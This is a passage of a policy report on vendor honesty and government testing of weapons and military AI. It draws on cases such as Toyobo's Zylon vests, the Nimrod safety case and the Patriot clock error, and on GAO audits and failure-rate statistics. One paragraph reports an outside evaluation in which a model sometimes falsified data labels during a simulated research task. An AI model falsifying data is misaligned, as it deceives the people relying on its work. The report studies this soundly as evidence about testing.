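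In 2023 3M agreed to pay more than $5 billion to settle the injury suits over its earplugs, over 500 times what it had paid under the False Claims Act. Damages under the act are based on the government's loss from buying a faulty product, and earplugs are cheap, while damages in injury suits are based on the harm to people. A software licence may also be cheap compared with the harm from a strike on the wrong target, so the act alone may not deter a developer much. But it is one of the few legal tools left when the victims are foreign civilians, who can seldom sue.

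### Body armor that weakened with wear

The Japanese company Toyobo was the only maker of Zylon, a strong fiber used in bulletproof vests. According to the US Department of Justice's *Japanese Fiber Manufacturer to Pay $66 Million for Alleged False Claims*, the government alleged that from at least 2001 Toyobo knew that Zylon degraded quickly in ordinary heat and humidity. The company allegedly published data that understated the problem. When one customer, Second Chance Body Armor, recalled some of its vests in late 2003, Toyobo allegedly ran a publicity campaign to persuade other manufacturers to keep selling theirs.

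In 2003 a bullet pierced a Zylon vest and seriously wounded a police officer in Forest Hills, Pennsylvania. Two years later the National Institute of Justice, which certifies police body armor, found that more than half of the used vests it tested could not stop bullets they had been certified to stop. It then withdrew certification from every vest containing Zylon.

Aaron Westrick, a former employee of Second Chance, filed a whistleblower suit in 2004. The government joined it in 2005 and sued Toyobo separately in 2007, but Toyobo did not settle until 2018, when it agreed to pay $66 million, of which Westrick received $5.8 million. Sixteen other companies and individuals had already paid about as much as Toyobo in total. Second Chance's founder, Richard Davis, gave up $1.2 million in frozen assets four months after the Toyobo settlement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former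 Second Chance Body Armor President Settles False Claims Act Case* (2018). The Justice Department used about $11 million of Toyobo's money to help police forces buy some 18,700 new vests, as it announced in *Recent False Claims Act Settlement Will Yield $11 Million*.

These are allegations, because no court ruled on whether Toyobo was liable. If they are true, the misleading data did more damage than no data would have. The government said Toyobo's conduct delayed by several years the government's own efforts to find out how badly Zylon degraded. Reassuring figures may lead a buyer to put off tests it would have had reason to run without them.

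Toyobo supplied the fiber for vests that other companies made, much as an AI developer supplies a model to an integrator, but Toyobo could still be liable under the False Claims Act. The vests met their standard when new, so a buyer who had seen only the original test results would have had no reason to doubt them. If an AI developer learns from one customer that its model's error rate has risen, it likewise has information that its other customers need.

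### A safety case with open hazards

The British armed forces have long relied on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A system card can just list test results, but a safety case must also explain why the results justify using the system. Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for British military aircraft.

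On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Nimrods had been flying for more than 30 years. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most probably after an overflow during mid-air refuelling. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

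BAE Systems, whose predecessor companies built and modified the aircraft, carried out the first two of the safety case's three phases. According to the review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*, BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the hazard posed by the hot pipe was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and "deliberately did not disclose" how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

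In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, BAE apologised for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. That admission is narrower than the report's finding of deliberate concealment.

The Ministry of Defence could have discovered the gap by reading the safety case it had bought. Its Nimrod team did not read BAE's reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of them. In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the Nimrods' base knew that the safety case existed. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

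An honest handover might not have saved the aircraft. The ministry's team later assessed the open hazards itself and classed the risk of fire from the hot pipe as "tolerable". Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for so long. But he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash. If BAE had told the meeting that 40 percent of the hazards were still open, the officials would have found it harder to sign.

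Haddon-Cave thought safety cases in general had become long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He wanted the ministry to keep them but rename them "risk cases", because the old name encouraged writers to assume safety and then argue for it. He wanted the armed forces to write them, with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and to keep them short and easy to understand. He also endorsed advice from two University of York engineers, John McDermid and Tim Kelly, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and show where work remains.

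The Pentagon would find it harder to write the case in-house for an AI model, because the developer has most of the test records. The developer could supply a short list of open hazards, worst first, and the Pentagon could write the argument for each use. Operators could then add what they know about the pace of work and the quality of the data.

### A warning with no number at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a small error in how the system's computer kept time.

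The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* describes a slight truncation of the clock's values, which produced an error proportional to the time on the clock. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, so the error grows to about 0.34 seconds.

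After detecting a missile, the Patriot's radar used the time and the missile's speed to predict where the missile would appear next. It then searched only a limited area around that point, called the range gate. In 100 hours, the clock lost enough time for a missile to travel 687 metres at about 2,000 metres a second, the speed implied by GAO's figures. The Patriot could not track a missile once the gate had shifted by 50 percent or more.

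| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns come from GAO. The last extends a measurement by Israeli forces, who found a 20 percent shift after eight hours. The shift grows steadily by 2.5 percentage points an hour, so it reaches 50 percent after 20 hours. The Army's Patriot project office received the Israeli data two weeks before the attack. It confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a software fix, but it did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run.

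On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a fix was on its way. It gave no figure for how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had assumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started around the day of the message or earlier. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

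Operators could have removed the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to restart every eight hours would have kept the shift to 20 percent or less until the fix arrived. The Patriot's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours, so the error would have mattered less in its original role. American commanders feared that data recorders might shut the system down and chose not to attach them, so they had less evidence of the shift than the Israelis.

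The Army's own project office issued the warning, so we can't judge the manufacturer's honesty from the failure, but it does show that an honest warning can be useless. AI developers run the same risk if they tell buyers that a model becomes less reliable with "very long" documents. An intelligence analyst needs to know whether that means 50 pages or 5,000, and whether splitting the document would help.

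A congressional subcommittee asked GAO to investigate, and GAO published its findings less than a year after the attack, without any court having to act.

### A hospital AI with almost no errors

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton, at least four major Texas hospitals had given the company patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

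In September 2024 Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, saying that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its error rate accurately. No court has decided which side is right, and Paxton did not give a different error rate in his announcement.

The dispute is partly about what the rate means. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries of hospital stays. If the rate counts errors per summary, the company was claiming fewer than 54 severe errors in all of them. If it counts errors per sentence, there could be many more. A hospital would also need to know who decided which errors were severe, and whether staff had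 corrected any before the count. To check the claim, the hospital would need doctors to compare hundreds of thousands of summaries with the original records.

The settlement requires Pieces to clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. It imposed no fine, although Texas consumer law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, as Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes. The agreement lasts five years. Paxton did not have to show that the software had injured a patient, so a regulator with this kind of power can act much earlier than an injured soldier's lawyer, although the remedy binds only one company.

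### Weapons scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies, a Massachusetts company, sells walk-through scanners that use AI to tell weapons from harmless objects. More than 800 American schools had them by 2024. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors.

In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school made its scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means the scanners flagged half of the students without weapons, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 students every morning. The scanner apparently could not keep both missed weapons and false alarms low, so neither rate meant much without the other. Setting a targeting aid's threshold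 involves the same tradeoff.

In 2023 Evolv offered schools a new setting designed to catch more knives. It then told them that the scanners would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase, and that the schools might need more staff. Schools could have used this information before they signed multi-year contracts.

The FTC also accused Evolv of misrepresenting an outside test. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) explains that Evolv advertised a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv helped design the experiment and worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report. A military buyer given a third-party evaluation should therefore ask who chose the tests and whether the developer could edit the results.

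A court approved a settlement in December 2024, about two years after the stabbing. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it said the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. Under the order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without reliable evidence, which must come from objective work by qualified people using methods their profession accepts. The Pentagon could put much the same requirement into a contract for a targeting model.

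Some schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 could cancel the rest of their contracts. The order excluded schools that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, presumably because they had been able to see how well the scanners worked. Schools got no refunds for what they had already paid. Ferguson noted that a 2021 Supreme Court decision limits the FTC to forward-looking remedies in this kind of case.

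### How the truth came out

In each case, someone had an unusual reason to examine the company's claims. Moldex was in a lawsuit with 3M, Westrick had worked for a company that made Zylon vests, and the Nimrod crash led to a public inquiry. Outsiders may have few such chances to examine claims about a targeting model used in secret.

For the same reason, these histories are poor evidence of how often sellers hide faults. If a concealed fault has a chance *q* of becoming public, *k* known cases imply roughly *k*/*q* concealed faults in total. Ten known cases would imply about 20 faults if *q* is 50 percent, and about 1,000 if it is 1 percent. Nobody knows *q*, and it probably varies widely between products. The count of known cases may also be too high, because companies sometimes settle false accusations.

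Even if researchers knew how many faults sellers had concealed, they could not calculate the rate of concealment without also knowing how many faults sellers had disclosed. Disclosed faults leave few public records. A company that reports a fault before the sale may fix it, lower its price or lose the contract, and none of these outcomes produces a lawsuit. To learn how often sellers' claims are accurate, researchers would have to test many systems, including those that nobody has complained about.

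## Government testing of weapons and AI, and what audits found

Since 1983 the Pentagon has had an office that oversees tests of major weapons, whether or not anyone has complained about them. These tests can reveal faults that a seller missed or didn't disclose. But the Pentagon has cut the office's staff by about half, and many of the AI products it buys fall outside the law that requires these tests.

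### An independent test office

Until the 1980s, the Army, Navy and Air Force tested their own weapons, and Congress got the results from officials who wanted to buy those weapons. Lawmakers of both parties suspected that the tests were too easy and that bad results weren't reaching them, so they created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to MeriTalk, the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director reports directly to the defense secretary and sends Congress an annual report.

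In one early case, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, in August 1985 because operational tests showed only a slight improvement over existing weapons. The Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

In developmental testing, engineers from the program office and usually the contractor check whether a system meets its specifications. In operational testing, typical military users try it under realistic combat conditions. A target detector could pass developmental testing by correctly labelling 90 percent of vehicles in stored video, then fail operational testing because tired crews cannot tell its high-confidence labels from its low-confidence ones.

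Under 10 U.S.C. 4171, the Pentagon may not take a major program beyond low-rate production (a small first batch) until operational testing is complete. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. DOT&E must approve the test plan and, after testing, report to the secretary and Congress on whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. DOT&E cannot block a purchase, but it can influence the decision by informing the people who can.

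The contractor's employees may not help conduct the operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. That exception could be large for AI, because software companies often station engineers with military users. If those engineers would work in the targeting cell during a war, they may also work there during the test. The test would then measure how the model performs with its maker's staff on hand, and a unit without them might get worse results.

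### AI purchases outside the production rule

Congress wrote the production rule for manufactured goods, so it fits software badly. In the defense act for fiscal 2020, Congress created a separate purchasing pathway for software. Programs on this pathway do not count as major programs unless a senior official decides otherwise, so they can reach troops without meeting the rule. A prototype under an other transaction agreement has not reached a production decision, even if troops already use it. Access to a hosted chatbot is a commercial service and has no production stage.

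The Pentagon can still test these purchases. DOT&E can put smaller programs on its oversight list, and Pentagon policies call for some testing on every route. The Pentagon's trials of new Claude models, for example, took place without a statutory requirement. Nothing in the court's account suggests that crews used the models under combat conditions, so these trials were closer to developmental testing.

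In December 2024, DOT&E issued Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It addresses problems that were rare with older weapons, such as software that changes after delivery and operators who must decide when to trust it. But DOT&E wrote the manual mainly for the programs it oversees, so a program office that licenses a commercial model may not have to follow it.

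### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) cut to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The office had 94 staff, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth's memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office. He argued that these functions slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops.

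Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). That would be more than $6 million for each of the 48 jobs, so most of the saving would have to come from something else, probably support contractors. Sources cited in Albon's *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (2025) said the office's plans to oversee testing of Golden Dome, a proposed missile shield for the United States, had also helped trigger the decision.

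GAO later audited the effects. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) quotes GAO's warning about weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. Commanders can often work around a weakness, but only if someone has documented it. An August letter to Hegseth from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the reorganization had "reduced DOT&E's capacity" to oversee tests.

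The office may shrink further, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon is also ending its public reports on weapons testing, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), published at the end of August. Those reports let researchers and allied governments compare a maker's claims with independent results. Without them, outsiders will depend more on what developers choose to publish.

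### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require an operator to approve each target. A commander may satisfy the directive by studying an area and then sending in a weapon that picks its own targets there.

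According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. Before the military uses it in operations, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for an urgent military need.

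The officials look for evidence of realistic testing, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or, if it cannot, stop or ask for further instructions. Its design must also minimise the likelihood and consequences of failure. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials have to judge whether a weapon's rate is acceptable, which they can do only if someone tells them what it is.

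Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend bases and ships are exempt from the senior review. A program office can therefore avoid the review if it can classify a weapon as semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) criticizes the lack of agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon and recommends updating the definitions.

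On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text seems to remain in force.

### What a legal review needs from the maker

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires member countries to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target.

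Reviewers need measurements to judge whether an AI weapon can tell military targets from civilian objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to these reviews lists accuracy and reliability among the things to examine. The maker can tell the reviewer what the system was designed to do, how it was tested, how often it missed military targets and how often it marked civilian objects as military. The reviewer also needs to know when the maker changes the model.

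How often a detector's flags are wrong depends on how common its targets are, as well as on its error rates. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles in any location. In a desert with 100 tanks and 100 other vehicles, it flags 90 tanks and one other vehicle. In a city with ten tanks among 10,000 other vehicles, it flags nine tanks and 100 other vehicles, so more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. The maker can supply the error rates, but estimating the share of wrong flags also requires knowing where the detector will be used, which only the military knows.

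Lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people counts as a means or method of warfare. If it does not, the Pentagon could review a missile without reviewing the model that proposed its target.

### The case for speed

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy memo aims to give the Pentagon new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. According to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), the memo also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not imposed by statute. The board cannot waive 10 U.S.C. 4171, which is a statute. It might be able to waive Directive 3000.09, which is only Pentagon policy, although the directive has its own waiver process. The strategy also calls for models free of sellers' limits on lawful military use.

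Hegseth gave the reasons in a January speech at SpaceX, quoted in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). He said military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what people intend. He also called it unacceptable that Pentagon staffing and committees work in cycles of months and years.

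The same urgency extends to drones. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, based on the idea that large numbers of cheap drones can beat expensive weapons. It falls under a project named after Agincourt, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army in 1415. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives the project until 1 October 2027 to have the command working at a basic level. According to the memo, the secretary is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

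The strategy has a serious argument behind it, because delay can also lead to deaths. Troops who wait for a better tool keep using a worse one, and by the time a nine-month test ends, the developer may have already replaced the model being tested. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

An invented example shows when waiting for a test is worthwhile. Suppose the current tool proposes eight wrong targets in every 100. A new model will probably propose only four, but it might propose 20. A test would show which, and the Pentagon would keep the current tool if the new model were worse. The table gives the average number of wrong targets per 100 proposals over a year, assuming the same number of proposals each month.

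| Chance that the new model is the good one | Use it at once | Test for one month first | Test for nine months first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8.8 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 7.1 |

If the Pentagon is only 70 percent confident in a model, even the nine-month test is better than no test. At 95 percent, the nine-month test does more harm than good, and the short one helps only slightly. So Hegseth's argument against slow testing is strong when officials already have good reason to trust the model. A developer's honest test results could be one such reason.

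### Whether a month is enough

NSPM-11 called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but one of its four pillars was assurance, which meant making sure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and compliant with the law. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum required new models to be deployed within about a month but did not name an office to do the assurance work or direct money to it.

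The testing workload has grown. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most classified networks to eight. If each supplier released three important models a year, testers would need to start a new evaluation about every two weeks. Kane and Chaudhry report no matching increase in staff or test facilities. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so there was not yet evidence that the new approach was even faster.

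They argue that rushed testing may slow adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model when nobody has established where it fails, and then stop using it. The Pentagon took a similar view in 2022, when it presented its "Responsible AI" programme as a way to overcome hesitancy. But operators can also trust a model too much. They may be less likely to question one that gives precise coordinates in confident prose, whether or not anyone has tested it.

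### What Congress has required and proposed

Section 1533 of the defense act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards and testing procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), but Congress left the Pentagon to set the standards. Basumallik and colleagues give deadlines of June 2027 for the framework and January 2028 for assessments of the major systems in use. By then, developers will probably have replaced most of the models that the Pentagon was using when the act passed.

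A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it in a year. That threshold would include a popular office chatbot but could leave out a specialised targeting tool with 60 users, even though the tool's mistakes could be far worse.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver of Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and must identify the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon need not send another notice if it extends the waiver. The section does not cover waivers of other testing policies, so it would not require the Barrier Removal Board to tell Congress if it waived one of those policies. Under Section 1507, the secretary must send Congress a certification before eliminating certain teams of cyber specialists who attack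 Pentagon systems as part of operational tests.

The two chambers' drafts for fiscal 2027 differ on autonomous weapons. The House text sets a 30-day goal for deploying new models but would give the Pentagon a year to update its autonomous weapons policy, including procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and stops each use of force. The Senate committee's text would write the directive's reviews into law. It would also require systems to let people intervene and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, which would help testers work out a real error rate after a strike.

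The strictest testing rules are in the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. It would require developmental and operational tests "regardless of the acquisition pathway", which would close the gap for software, prototypes and commercial services. The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to recommend, prioritise or engage targets. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon could include software that cues targets for an operator, but the Pentagon could argue that a planning platform such as Maven is not a weapon system.

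Testers would have to include a realistic civilian presence. They could also examine whether operators have enough time to question and reject a recommendation. Weapons that need senior approval would need it again, along with a new legal review, if the algorithm, mission or expected enemy changed materially from what officials had approved. If a new language model counts as such a change, the Pentagon would struggle to replace one every month.

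The bill puts these duties on the Pentagon and does not require developers to hand over test results. But it would require that trained Pentagon staff be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources as far as possible, which a program office could arrange only with the developer's help. DOT&E would also have to approve test plans, set monitoring standards and keep a central record of failures. An office of 46 people would struggle to do all this for hundreds of AI projects.

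### An audit of test policy

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) examined whether the Pentagon's policies would lead to good tests. The auditors compared those policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development, using digital twins and threads, and collecting feedback from users throughout. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular product that engineers keep up to date. A digital thread links the data from its design, manufacture and use.

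The policies for software and for urgent purchases contained some of these practices. The policies for major programs and for the "middle tier", a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, mostly did not, although these programs account for most weapons spending. So software that the production rule doesn't cover may, at least on paper, be tested under a better policy than a fighter jet.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to require a formal process for getting users' feedback. All 13 were still open in March 2026. The promised completion dates ranged from the end of 2026 to January 2028.

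The audit is good evidence of what the rules require but weaker evidence of how well testers find faults, which also depends on their skill and on staffing. It also shows that speed and testing can go together, since the companies GAO studied bring complicated products to market quickly by testing early and often.

### An audit of 13 AI purchases

In April 2026 GAO reported on 13 AI purchases: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at the Department of Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials responsible. They picked the Pentagon's four from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. They chose all 13 for variety, so the results do not describe federal purchases in general.

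In some cases, a company brought an AI product to an agency that had written no specific requirements for AI. Testers can then check the product only against the seller's description. Officials also told GAO they had trouble finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency without such experts may not notice that a seller's accuracy figure comes from an easy test.

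None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, including which contract terms on testing or data rights had worked. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to start doing so. GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* describes a better example, in which the General Services Administration tested the reliability of several AI products before awarding multiyear contracts.

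### A survey about ten AI projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, is the closest look at how Pentagon teams manage the risks of their AI systems. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI as of February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included tools for recognising targets and helping with tactical decisions.

Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project had no requirements that matched the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. NPR reports that most teams had taken at least first steps towards following the principles and that some projects were at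 an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division can employ ten people but had filled only three of the posts by February, and GAO reported that it was unlikely to fill the rest. The division is supposed to build trust through testing and monitoring, but also to speed up adoption and remove policy barriers. DOT&E has no duty to promote what it tests. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to clarify responsibilities and address the staff shortage but had carried out neither by 22 October.

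A sample of ten gives only a rough idea of the other projects. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent (a 95 percent confidence interval), or roughly 25 to 245 of the 378 projects. GAO did not draw them at random, so even this range may be wrong. The officials were also describing their own projects, and they may have presented them favourably or not known what a colleague had planned.

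The survey's three counterexamples would disprove a claim that every Pentagon AI project had a monitoring plan its managers understood. But the survey did not measure how often any of the ten systems fails.

### What testing can replace

The Pentagon should prefer the error rate it measured to the developer's for any task it has tested well, because it can test with its own data, crews and equipment and has no product to sell.

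Testers still need some facts that only the developer has. If the developer trained its model on the same images the Pentagon tests it on, the score will be too high, and the testers may have no way of knowing. They also need to know what changed between versions, or they will have to repeat every test. The law bars the contractor's staff from running operational tests, but testers may still use the contractor's records to plan them.

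The developer's records help testers most when time is short. Suppose operators will use a model in 200 combinations of task and setting, ten of which are dangerous, and testers have time to examine only 20. If they choose at random, they will find one dangerous combination on average. If the developer gives them a list of 30 suspected combinations that includes eight of the dangerous ones, they will find about five by testing 20 from the list.

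A buyer that does no testing could use the same list by avoiding all 30 combinations. It would escape eight of the ten dangers but still face the two that the developer missed, and it would give up 22 safe uses that testing would let it keep. Under pressure, commanders would probably ignore warnings that are wrong most of the time.

For a buyer that does not run its own tests, error rates are less useful than warnings. The buyer cannot tell whether a rate from daytime desert footage applies to a city at night, or whether the developer reported the rate honestly. Toyobo's reassuring data on Zylon allegedly delayed the government's own tests by years. Checking even a few of a developer's figures gives a buyer some evidence about the others, and developers that expect such checks have more reason to report accurately.

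The Pentagon has to secure this help before it signs a contract. GAO's first recommendation in its audit of test policy was to give testers a say in how a program plans its purchases, including how they will get access to digital twins, which contractors often control. Access to a developer's test records needs the same early planning, because testers who join after the contract is signed may have no right to see them.

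## What can be measured about AI failure rates, and how to state it

A buyer with access to a model and its test records still has to decide how many tests to run and how to report the results, and both decisions are harder when failures are rare.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, the tester can calculate a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate by finding the *p* that would give such a run only a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

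If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 1 percent. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Checking 30,000 answers at two minutes each would take an analyst 1,000 hours.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of this size. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified none. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700. But in 10,000 baseline runs, the model falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17 percent (95 percent interval 0.10 to 0.27 percent). A buyer who saw only the first result would expect a failure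 rate less than a tenth of the baseline.

Trials are often less independent than they look. A developer could reach 30,000 by taking 300 pictures of vehicles from each of 100 videos, but pictures from the same video share the same lighting, camera and background. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of pictures per video and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a video are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.1, the 30,000 pictures count as about 970 independent trials. A test with no failures would then show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 320.

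### From error rates to wrong nominations

The share of a targeting aid's nominations that are wrong depends on how common real targets are. Suppose an aid examines 1,000 objects, of which 200 are military targets. If it misses 10 percent of the targets and wrongly nominates 5 percent of the other objects, it nominates 180 targets and 40 other objects, so about 18 percent of its nominations are wrong.

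The table shows what happens as targets become rarer and the two error rates stay the same.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets nominated | Targets missed | Other objects nominated | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 25 | 5% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 18% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 | 85% |

With only ten targets, the developer would have to cut the rate of false nominations from 5 percent to 0.2 percent to bring the share of wrong nominations back to 18 percent. Testers would need at least 1,500 trials on objects that are not targets to confirm a rate that low.

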